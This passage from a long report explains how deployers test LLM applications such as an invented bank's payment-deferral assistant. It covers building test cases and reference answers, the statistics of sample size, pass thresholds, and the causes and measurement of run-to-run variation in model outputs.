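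The separate checks help locate a fault. If the application misreads a polyp's size, its developers might add examples of the abbreviations that doctors use. If it reads every fact correctly and still recommends the wrong interval, the problem is in how it applies the guidelines. The hospital might then do better to let the code make the recommendation, since the code already exists and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

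The tests also found recommendations that were right even though the facts behind them were wrong. According to the case study, this happens because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either many polyps or one large polyp. An application that miscounts the polyps will still give the right advice to a patient who also has a large one. A test that checks only the final recommendation would miss this error, which could then harm a patient whose polyps are all small.

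SoftServe's code was an imperfect oracle. It did not cover some edge cases, and the testers sometimes could not see how a recommendation followed from the guidelines. They had also planned to check whether the experts' labels were consistent, for example that a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) did not give a size for the largest one, but did not get to this during the pilot.

The exercise took about 30 hours and used about 100 anonymised reports, which the participants considered too few to capture the variety of real documents. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks were more reliable than the old score. The reasoning for the checks is still convincing, at least for tasks with a short list of facts and a written decision rule, such as the deferral decision. Somebody will still have to read the letter to a customer who has just lost a job, because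 its tone cannot be judged against such a list or rule.

### Finding cases and writing reference answers

Thirteen of the pilot's 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty that the AI Verify Foundation recorded. Testers ran standard benchmarks on only five applications, and used them for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code rather than to check answers against a deployer's internal documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from the testing of Synapxe's public health assistant, that fixed or universal test sets were inadequate for real applications.

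Past cases are the obvious source of test cases, but they are rarely ready to use. Changi General Hospital had plenty of patient records and still needed experts to label them. Privacy may rule out real records altogether. According to the AI Verify Foundation's account, the wealth manager kept its own prompts and documents out of the assessment and used data from LatticeFlow AI, so the testing concentrated on the underlying model. The tests therefore revealed little about how the system handles the wealth manager's own documents, which is where a context gap would appear. The team also found serious flaws in public benchmarks and had to correct many of them before use.

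Invented cases avoid the privacy problem, but they take a lot of skilled work. Standard Chartered began with 20 synthetic client profiles and two draft emails for each, then worked with PwC to make more, including unusual ones. According to the case study, this took the bank about 100 hours and PwC about 520, while the language models cost only a few hundred US dollars. Much of the effort went into creating realistic clients and turning the bank's requirements into tests.

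The insurer's tester, Verify AI, found a cheaper way to produce test cases in bulk. It split the chatbot's source document, which is about 200 pages long, into pieces and had a language model write questions about each piece. According to the case study, Verify AI produced 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 on road safety topics that the document might not cover, and 50,000 adversarial ones, for less than £1,000 in model fees and under 50 hours of work. This approach suits a chatbot that answers from a single public document. Questions written from the document always have answers in it, but drivers will ask about other things too, so the road safety queries were also necessary.

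Testers can also deliberately remove or corrupt data in a good case. Resaro, another testing firm in the pilot, took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and numerical errors. At the invented bank, a tester could remove the scanned letter about the earlier deferral from a complete customer file and expect the assistant to flag the missing history.

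Subject-matter experts can suggest test cases for subtler errors. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a model that mistook "collateral ligament" in a medical report for a financial instrument, which spoiled all of its later analysis. The language of the test inputs can also affect results. At the technology arm of a Thai bank, an internal assistant seemed to resist attacks better in Thai written with Roman letters, but AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* attributes this to the assistant's failure to understand the input.

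Each case then needs a reference answer, and the question must contain enough detail for only one answer to be correct. Resaro ran into this problem when it tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law. Its *Grounding Legal Research* notes that a small change in the framing of a legal question can change the correct answer, and that newer judgments can supersede older ones. Similarly, an expert can't answer "Can this customer defer for three months?" until the tester specifies the product, the date of the last deferral and the version of the policy in force.

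The reference answer can be a list of constraints rather than a model letter. Zhou suggests constraints such as values that an answer must include and statements that it must not contradict. For a granted deferral, an expert might require the new payment date and a statement that interest continues to build up, and prohibit any suggestion that the bank has cancelled the payments.

The list of required facts matters because many accuracy scores ignore omissions. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes tests of a tool that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. The testers broke each answer into claims and checked each one against the input data. An answer with three true claims would get full marks on this measure even if it left out the professional licence that the job requires.

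The same project tested for bias by changing one attribute of an invented candidate, such as gender or race, and comparing the answers. It did not test age, marital status or disability, although Singapore's fair employment guidelines cover them. Limits like these are normal in a project of 44 working days, but the person who approves the release needs to know about them.

### How many cases are enough

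Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of all cases. The chance that one random case passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the test reveals at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the deferral assistant gets 1 per cent of requests wrong, a test of 100 cases has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one error and a 37 per cent chance of producing a perfect score. With 300 cases, the chance of catching an error rises to 95 per cent.

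When a test run produces no failures, testers usually need to work out the highest failure rate that is still plausible. The conventional 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate p at which all n cases would pass only 5 per cent of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 300 cases with no failures is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, or about 20 wrong drafts a month at 2,000 requests a month.

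A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report underestimates how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts produce one failure on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is only about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 prompts, and reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that nobody can find rare failures by brute force alone.

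Each failure raises the bound. One failure in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent, and two give about 2.1 per cent. A team that wants to show a rate below 1 per cent while allowing one failure needs 473 cases. It has to set the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Standard Chartered's first 40 drafts came from 20 client profiles, and if the tool mishandles a particular kind of client, both drafts for that client are likely to be wrong. Twenty profiles with no errors leave an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the error rate, whereas 40 independent cases would leave about 7 per cent. The job-matching testers looked for hallucinations using 100 invented candidates and 900 reworded versions of them. Rewording is a good way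 to test whether phrasing changes the answer, but the resulting 1,000 cases are not independent.

It also assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of real ones. Experts often pick difficult cases, which helps find faults but makes the failure rate hard to interpret, so results from random and hand-picked cases are better reported separately. Suppose 100 of the bank's requests a month, or 5 per cent, come from customers with an earlier deferral. If the testers draw 300 cases at random from this group and all pass, the rate of wrong drafts within the group is probably below 1 per cent, or one a month. A random sample of all requests would need about 6,000 cases to include 300 from this group.

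Finally, the cases have to be new to the system. Developers who adjust a prompt until it passes the test set may have fixed only the cases in the set. Something like this may have happened with the prompt at Changi General Hospital, though confirming it would take further investigation. The usual safeguard is to hold back some cases until the end. The old cases remain useful for checking that a fix has not broken something else, as fixes occasionally did with a medical school's training voicebot in AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

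### Thresholds and sign-off

It makes more sense to sort errors by the harm they could do and set a limit for each group than to use a single pass mark, which counts an awkward greeting and a wrongful refusal equally. The invented bank might choose the limits below. The last column gives the number of random cases that must all pass to support each limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| Error in the draft | Highest acceptable rate | Drafts a month at that rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
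| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses an eligible customer in financial difficulty | 0.1% | 2 | About 3,000 |
| Gives the wrong reason for a correct decision | 1% | 20 | About 300 |
| Uses a clumsy or overly formal tone | 5% | 100 | About 60 |

The first row is a problem for a bank that can afford to label only a few hundred cases. The bank can concentrate its tests on the customers most at risk, such as those with earlier deferrals. It can also take part of the decision away from the model. For example, ordinary code can block an approval until the software has found the customer's deferral history, and testers can check that code in the conventional way. Or the bank can accept weaker evidence and rely on staff to catch the remaining errors. It should then include the cost of careful review when deciding whether the assistant is worth having.

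No formula can determine the limits, but the error rate of the current process is a useful starting point. The draft EU rules on medicines manufacturing would require companies to match or improve on that rate. If the bank's credit officers now give the wrong reason in 3 per cent of letters, a limit of 1 per cent would be demanding, while a limit of 5 per cent would allow more errors than customers get now. If nobody has measured the current rate, staff can estimate it by having experts grade a sample of past letters with the scoring rules planned for the assistant.

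Zhou argues that organisations should decide in advance what each test result will lead to, such as a blocked release or a further review, because otherwise even well-designed tests may change nothing. Zhou's framework leaves the thresholds to the organisation, and the public case studies from Standard Chartered and Changi General Hospital don't give any either. Deployers will therefore find very few precedents for setting pass marks, although many metrics are available.

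Zhou also recommends separating the people who design and run the tests from those who review them. At the bank, developers could run the cases, a credit officer could approve the reference answers, and an independent validation team could challenge both. The AI Verify Foundation reports that in May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit outside testers, to make them easier to trust.

The business owner who signs off may not know what a faithfulness score is. The wealth manager's team had to translate technical metrics for colleagues who needed to understand their effect on risk. "No failures in 300 cases" sounds safer than it is, so the sign-off should also state that up to 20 customers a month could still receive a wrong draft unless staff catch the error. It should also list what nobody tested. Under the UK's senior managers' regime, a manager who accepted those limits in writing,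 with reasons, will find it easier to show that they took reasonable steps than one who signed off on percentages alone.

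## Why the same question gets different answers, and how to measure it

Signing off on 300 cases with no reported failures assumes that each case has a single result. With a language model, the same case can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday even if the prompt, the documents and the customer's file haven't changed. Suppose the lookup now fetches the scanned letter for the customer who lost a job and had already deferred payments in the spring, so the model has every fact it needs. It correctly refuses the deferral in nine runs out of ten and grants it in the other. A team that runs the case once will probably record a pass and never learn that the model sometimes grants the deferral.

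A deployer can remove some causes of this variation but can only measure the effect of others.

### Chance in the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters this draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula. If word i has the score yᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of choosing that word is:

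e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible words. Suppose the deferral assistant has only two candidates for the next word, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "grant" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "refuse" 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent at 0.5 and to more than 99 per cent at 0.2. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction always to take the highest-scoring word.

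One randomly drawn word can change the whole answer, because each later word depends on the words before it. A letter that happens to open with "We are pleased to" will probably grant the request.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) measured the effect of temperature using 32 invented financial cases and a small model on a local computer. At temperature zero, every repeat of a case produced the same decision. Han then left the temperature at its default and varied the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. On average, 91 per cent of a case's runs gave its most common decision. With the temperature still at its default and no seed supplied, the average was 83 per cent.

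Many deployers can no longer set the temperature to zero. Han reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that does so. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports the same for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as does *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A bank that builds on one of these models has to accept the provider's default and measure how much the answers vary. It should also be careful when comparing suppliers, because repeated runs at temperature zero capture only the variation that comes from the server, while repeated runs at a default setting also include variation from random sampling.

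### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers even when the software always takes the highest-scoring word, which should make the answer repeatable. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to how servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes a score for each possible next word from very many such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently for a large batch than for a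 small one, which changes the scores very slightly. Usually this makes no difference, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the answers differ from that word on. The user cannot control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 words or pieces of words, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test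 on a smaller model, this change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing answers, and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models on a server. A hospital or bank that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore accept slower output in exchange for identical answers. One that buys access to a model can do this only if the provider offers a deterministic mode.

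Besides batching, changing the number or version of the processors can alter answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) shows. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a tiny difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows.

For short decisions, the effect seems small but real. Han ran the 32 cases on a hosted Claude Haiku model at temperature zero, and one decision in 320 differed from the usual one. With Claude Opus 5 at its default settings, one in 960 did. The Opus 5 change turned a clear credit approval into a referral, and the model gave a defensible reason, a single late payment on the applicant's record. Han sensibly presents these results as proof that such changes happen, not as an estimate of how often.

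A model can make the same choice twice but give it a different probability each time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted models that return a choice and a probability instead of text, sending each the same 50 comparisons twice. Four models made the same choice every time and the fifth did so in 96 per cent of cases, but for most of them the probability shifted by 0.007 to 0.039 on average. If the invented bank sent every request with a probability below 0.8 to its specialist team, a few customers close to that threshold would go to a different team from one run to the next.

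### When the input only looks the same

Other differences arise because the model reads something different, although the user believes the question has not changed.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the order of the retrieved passages can affect the answer. Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM report in *LLM Output Drift* (2025) that setting the temperature to zero had not been enough to keep answers consistent in earlier runs, partly because the order of the passages changed. They fixed the order by sorting passages by relevance score, then breaking ties by the importance of the section and then by fixed identification numbers. Ties can matter even more if only the best five passages go into the prompt. At the bank, the page with the twelve-month limit might come fifth in one run and sixth in the next, when the prompt would not include the rule. The deployer fully controls this cause and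 can remove it with little effort.

Small changes in wording are harder to control. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts on two older, small models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, this fraction was 0.24 for exact repeats and 0.57 when the prompts were reworded slightly, for example with synonyms. The measure counts any change in the text, so many of those differences were probably harmless.

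In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a task makes a system fail. They divide the system's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the original ones and cap the result at 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes their results, this ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across 15 models.

Lending decisions may be steadier than that. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested how emotional wording affects mortgage, refinancing and small-business loan decisions in eight models, and the average decision moved by no more than 0.4 per cent. An average can hide changes, though, if about as many applicants gain an approval as lose one. Requests also differ in more than emotion. If a customer writes "payment holiday" instead of "deferral", the lookup may fetch different policy pages, and only tests with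 real users will show which words customers choose.

Earlier turns of a conversation also become part of the prompt. If one credit officer asks the assistant whether a customer seems reliable before requesting a draft, and a colleague does not, the model receives different prompts from the two. *History Anchors* (2026) runs a test of this kind, giving 17 models a history of earlier actions to read before they face a decision. In Nicholson's experiment, feeding the previous answer back into the prompt made GPT-4o mini slightly less variable, with a fraction of 0.20 instead of 0.24, but this consistency does not help if the previous answer was wrong. To measure run-to-run variation, testers should start every repeat in a new conversation and test long conversations separately.

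Answers can also drift over time because the provider updates the model, and repeated runs on a single day will not reveal this.

### Measuring agreement between answers

The simplest measure is the exact-match rate, the share of answers or questions for which the text is identical across runs. Atil and colleagues showed early on that it can be misleading. They ran five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. They counted the questions on which all ten texts were identical, and those on which the model chose the same option all ten times. On one task, about joke versions of band and film names, GPT-4o chose the same option every time for 95.2 per cent of the questions but never produced ten identical texts. Accuracy also differed by as much as 15 per cent between runs on some tasks. The models are now old,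 but the gap between the two counts is still a good reason to decide what has to match before measuring consistency.

Exact matching remains the right test for output that another program reads. If the bank's payment system is programmed for "GRANT" and receives "Granted", it may reject an instruction that a person would understand.

For decisions, testers can use what UOB and its tester PwC call the stability metric. If a team runs a case K times and the most common answer appears m times, then:

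stability = m / K

The customer with the earlier deferral gets nine refusals and one approval in ten runs, so the stability is 0.9. Han averages the same quantity over all cases. With three permitted decisions, the most common one must appear in at least a third of the runs, so a stability of 0.33 is the worst possible score even though it is well above zero.

Letters and summaries need a measure of meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

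cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. PwC's method reports both the average and the lowest similarity across repeated answers. The lowest is often more informative, since one strange letter among ten barely affects the average. But two letters that differ only in the date of the next payment will usually score close to 1, even though the customer needs that date.

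Khatchadourian and Franco therefore also measure factual drift, which compares the sources and figures in two answers, O₁ and O₂:

FD(O₁, O₂) = 1[the citations differ] + 1[|number₁ − number₂| > 0.05]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. They report the share of runs with any mismatch. The 0.05 is a 5 per cent tolerance, which they take from accounting practice on how large an error must be to matter. That may suit a summary of a company's accounts, but it is far too generous for a deferral letter, where 5 per cent of a £1,200 payment is £60. The bank would want no tolerance for amounts and dates. The formula also misses a change from "refuse" to "grant" if both letters cite the same policy page and the same figures, so it works only alongside a check on the decision.

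### Measuring whether answers stay correct

Agreement between runs says nothing about whether the answers are right. Let p be the probability that the assistant decides a particular case correctly in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability that k runs are all correct is:

pᵏ

Researchers often write this as pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep the one that works may care about pass@k. A bank sends each customer one letter, so it needs every run to be right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting whether all k runs succeed, because average accuracy measures what a system can do rather than how dependably it does it.

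For the customer with the earlier deferral, p is 0.9, so a test with a single run passes nine times in ten. The chance of eight correct decisions in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so eight runs would expose the fault only 57 per cent of the time. A team that wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault needs 29 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. The results of repeated pass-or-fail runs have a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

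1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.9 the outcome consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. The table shows what happens at other values.

| Share of runs decided correctly | Chance that eight runs are all correct | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.000001% | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |

Outcome consistency is worth reporting only alongside accuracy, because a case that the assistant always decides wrongly gets a perfect consistency score. So would every request for a second deferral if the lookup never fetched scanned letters. On a set of airline customer service tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page shows almost the same consistency, 0.795, but an accuracy of 60.3 per cent.

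Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are spread across cases. Suppose two assistants are each right 90 per cent of the time. The first is right in 90 per cent of runs on every case, while the second is always right on 90 per cent of the cases and always wrong on the rest. The chance that eight runs on a randomly chosen case are all correct is 43 per cent for the first assistant and 90 per cent for the second. To see this difference, testers have to calculate pᵏ for each case, where p is the accuracy on that case and k is the number of runs, and then take the average. Raising the overall accuracy to the power of k gives 43 per cent for both assistants.

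Rabanser and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never made a mistake would be reliable, but reply that current models are far from that. Predictable failures are also easier to manage. If the second assistant fails on every customer with an earlier deferral, the bank can send those customers to its specialist team once somebody notices the pattern, but until then they bear all of the errors.

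Using a small number of runs overstates outcome consistency on average. With p = 0.9, five runs are all correct 59 per cent of the time, which gives a perfect score. The average score from five runs is about 0.71, while the true value is 0.64. The Princeton team chose a formula that describes the observed runs and does not correct for this. An earlier version had a worse fault. It gave zero to any task on which the runs were not unanimous. The team has since corrected that fault, so the range of 30 to 75 per cent in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, an early summary of the work, no longer applies.

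### The test of UOB's chatbot

UOB's chatbot, one of the applications in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, helps selected staff extract information from public company documents, such as sustainability reports and financial statements. Staff choose a prompt from a library, then review and correct the answer before using it. According to the AI Verify Foundation, PwC used documents from ten companies to design tests of the chatbot's accuracy, completeness and robustness.

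For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, PwC compared the answers with reference answers and used the stability metric to check whether repeated runs agreed. The case study mentions a variant that measures the share of runs that remain correct. This variant is better wherever a reference answer exists, because a chatbot cannot score well on it by repeating a mistake. For questions that required reasoning, PwC used cosine similarity to compare the meaning of repeated answers. An LLM judge also split each answer into clauses and looked for relevant passages in the source document. It recorded a contradiction if a passage contradicted the clause and a hallucination if it found no relevant passage. It also listed any parts of the question that the answer did not address.

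The work took three people at UOB about 80 hours and ten people at PwC about 520 hours. Language model fees were negligible.

Even so, the test did not establish how the chatbot performs in production. UOB kept its actual prompts and its internal questions and expert-approved answers confidential, so PwC wrote its own, which UOB reviewed. Because the bank was concerned about the performance of other applications on the chatbot's infrastructure, the testers worked in a sandbox, a separate testing environment, and pasted in every prompt by hand. The case study describes the results as only a proxy for the live tool and publishes no scores.

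The sandbox especially affects repeated runs. A quiet test server may group requests quite differently from a busy live one, so answers could look steadier in the test than in daily use. Copying prompts by hand also makes it laborious to run a case 29 times. A bank planning such a test would do well to arrange automated access first, even if approval takes longer.

### What the IBM and Princeton studies found

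Khatchadourian and Franco's study is probably the most direct attempt to measure this variation on financial tasks. They tested five models on three tasks at two temperatures and ran each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in all. The models answered questions about the annual filings of three large US banks, turned requests into database queries, and wrote client summaries in a fixed format. The table shows the share of identical answers at temperature zero.

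| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that financial firms should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated tasks, and they label GPT-OSS 120B "non-compliant". The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. With groups of 16, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81 per cent, and a score of 12.5 per cent with anything from 3.5 to 36 per cent. GPT-OSS 120B's consistency on database queries rose to 31 per cent at a higher temperature. Added randomness should lower consistency, so this looks like noise in a small sample. The headline scores also rely on strict string matching, so two answers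 that differ by one comma count as different. As the study acknowledges, exact-match scores do not show whether either answer was correct.

Khatchadourian and Franco attribute the variation in very large models to their architecture, but this explanation is also doubtful because they tested only one model with more than 100 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large as that one by changing the software on the server, so size alone does not prevent repeatable output.

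The differences between tasks are more useful to a deployer. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still produced identical database queries in every run, while all five varied in their answers about the filings. The invented bank could therefore have the model first fill in a short form with the decision, the reason and the new payment date, and then write the letter from the form. The bank could test the form very strictly and the letter more loosely.

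The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is broader, covering 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using software tools over several steps, and were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with refunds, bookings and cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways and made the tools fail at random.

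Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate model, which completes 16.7 per cent of its tasks, scores 0.80. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is the same. They handled broken tools well and reworded instructions less well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. On the tracker's GAIA results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

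The airline tasks are more like the deferral assistant's work, and the most common rule violation in them was a wrong charge or refund. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and the researchers tested only one agent design on each benchmark. They also note that running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

### Measurements on newer models

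More recent tests suggest that variation depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight frontier models the same 100 customer comments and asked for the main reasons for the feedback, the worst problems and the most wanted features. They requested ten runs for each question and measured theme churn. If two answers contain K₁ and K₂ themes, and M of these match in meaning, then:

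theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two lists of three problems share two, their churn is 0.33. Among the models that returned enough valid answers, Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, with an average churn of 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.88. A complaints team that asked one of these models for its customers' three worst problems could get a substantially different list each time.

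These figures depend on how similar two themes must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs on the 100 comments, Fable's churn was 0.55 under the study's main rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one. The ranking of the approaches depended less on the rule. Churn was far lower under every rule when software sorted every comment into fixed categories in advance and the model worked from those. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, it fell from 0.77 to 0.10. The fixed categories could still be wrong, and Bagal and colleagues say they measured stability, not correctness.

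Variation between runs also makes it harder to choose a model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) tested four Claude models on building forecasts from disguised financial data, using ten versions of the task that left progressively more to the agent. In seven of the ten, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs. On the most tightly specified version, runs of the same model differed more from each other than the models' typical results did. A bank that tests each supplier's model only once may therefore choose one that did better by chance.

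Han's experiments show that a stable system can still be arbitrary. At temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents built on the same small model each repeated their own decisions perfectly, yet they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. Han also warns that a system can score perfectly by giving every applicant the same answer, such as referral to a specialist. To detect this, Han measures the spread of decisions on a scale from 0, when all cases get the same decision, to 1, when cases divide evenly among the permitted decisions. A score near zero on a varied set of cases should worry a tester, but an even spread is not the target, since most deferral requests may well deserve approval.

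Running a case several times and taking the majority decision can reduce variation. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) tested three older OpenAI models on finance and accounting tasks, with 50 runs over 50 days, and found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five runs. For the customer whose case the assistant decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, the majority decision is right 97 per cent of the time with three independent runs and 99 per cent with five.

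Voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is more common. If p is 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time. Voting also hides disagreement between runs, which is a useful signal. The bank could run each request three times and pass any split decision to its specialist team, although that would triple the cost of the model and would miss any mistake that all three runs share.

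### Whether the text has to be identical

Khatchadourian and Franco justify their strict matching by stating that "Regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs." The guidance they cite is less strict. As they describe it, the Financial Stability Board calls for consistent and traceable decisions, the Bank for International Settlements for clear accountability, and the US derivatives regulator for proper documentation. Of the four regimes described earlier, only the draft Annex 22 rules out varying output, and only for critical uses.

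Identical output still lets an investigator rerun an old case to check that the log is genuine, and it lets a tester detect any change automatically without deciding whether it matters. But rerunning a case also requires the original version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. The bank has to keep each draft and its inputs anyway, so it does not need a rerun to prove what the reviewer saw.

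Opponents of strict matching argue that only the decision and the facts have to be stable. A regulator that accepts the judgement of several credit officers already accepts some variation, and there is good evidence that wording can vary harmlessly. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of a program in each experiment at temperature zero. Every version was correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments. Wang and Wang found that repeated summaries and answers had an average similarity of meaning above 0.94, while their length typically varied by 8 to 15 per cent. Their models also classified the tone of financial sentences more consistently than human experts in over half of the cases, and less consistently in fewer than 9 per cent.

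This argument is the stronger one if "the facts" covers more than figures and citations. The assistant might grant a deferral with the correct dates in all ten runs but mention in only seven that interest keeps building up. The decision is stable and the factual drift may well be zero, yet three customers in ten would not learn what the deferral costs them. The reasons for a decision also matter, because a customer who wants to challenge a refusal has to know what to challenge. The bank can catch both kinds of variation by checking every run against the expert's list of required and prohibited statements, which is more informative than comparing the runs with one another.

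Some passages do need identical wording in every letter, such as a notice approved by the bank's lawyers. Ordinary code can insert these passages after the model has drafted the rest, and an exact-match test can confirm that they are there.

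## Expert reviewers and automated judges

If the invented bank runs 300 test cases ten times each, it has 3,000 draft letters to grade. At five minutes each, a credit officer would need 250 hours to check them against the expert's list of required and prohibited statements. Some experts are also expensive, and oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour according to *Metric Match* (2026). Most deployers therefore let ordinary code check what it can, have experts grade a sample, and leave much of the rest to an LLM judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so testers have to compare its grades with the experts' before relying on it.

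### How testers grade an answer

Rule-based checks, such as the one on the new payment date, are the cheapest, but they can't measure how clearly a letter explains the interest. Experts assess clarity using a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score.

An LLM judge can work from the same rubric. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes such a judge for ChatInvent, an assistant that AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. A rule-based check compares the software tools ChatInvent used with those the testers expected. The judge receives the user's question, the answer, notes on what a good answer should include, and the expected and actual tool use. It grades completeness, relevance, clarity of structure, and whether the assistant stayed within its intended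 scope. For each criterion, it returns one of three fixed labels, such as "partially complete", and a short justification. The justification can help testers find faults, but Payzun and colleagues warn that judges sometimes make up reasons for arbitrary scores.

Like a faithfulness metric, an automated judge that is given only the assistant's prompt will fail to detect any information the lookup didn't retrieve, so the bank's testers have to give it the complete file or the expert's reference answer.

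### What rubrics miss

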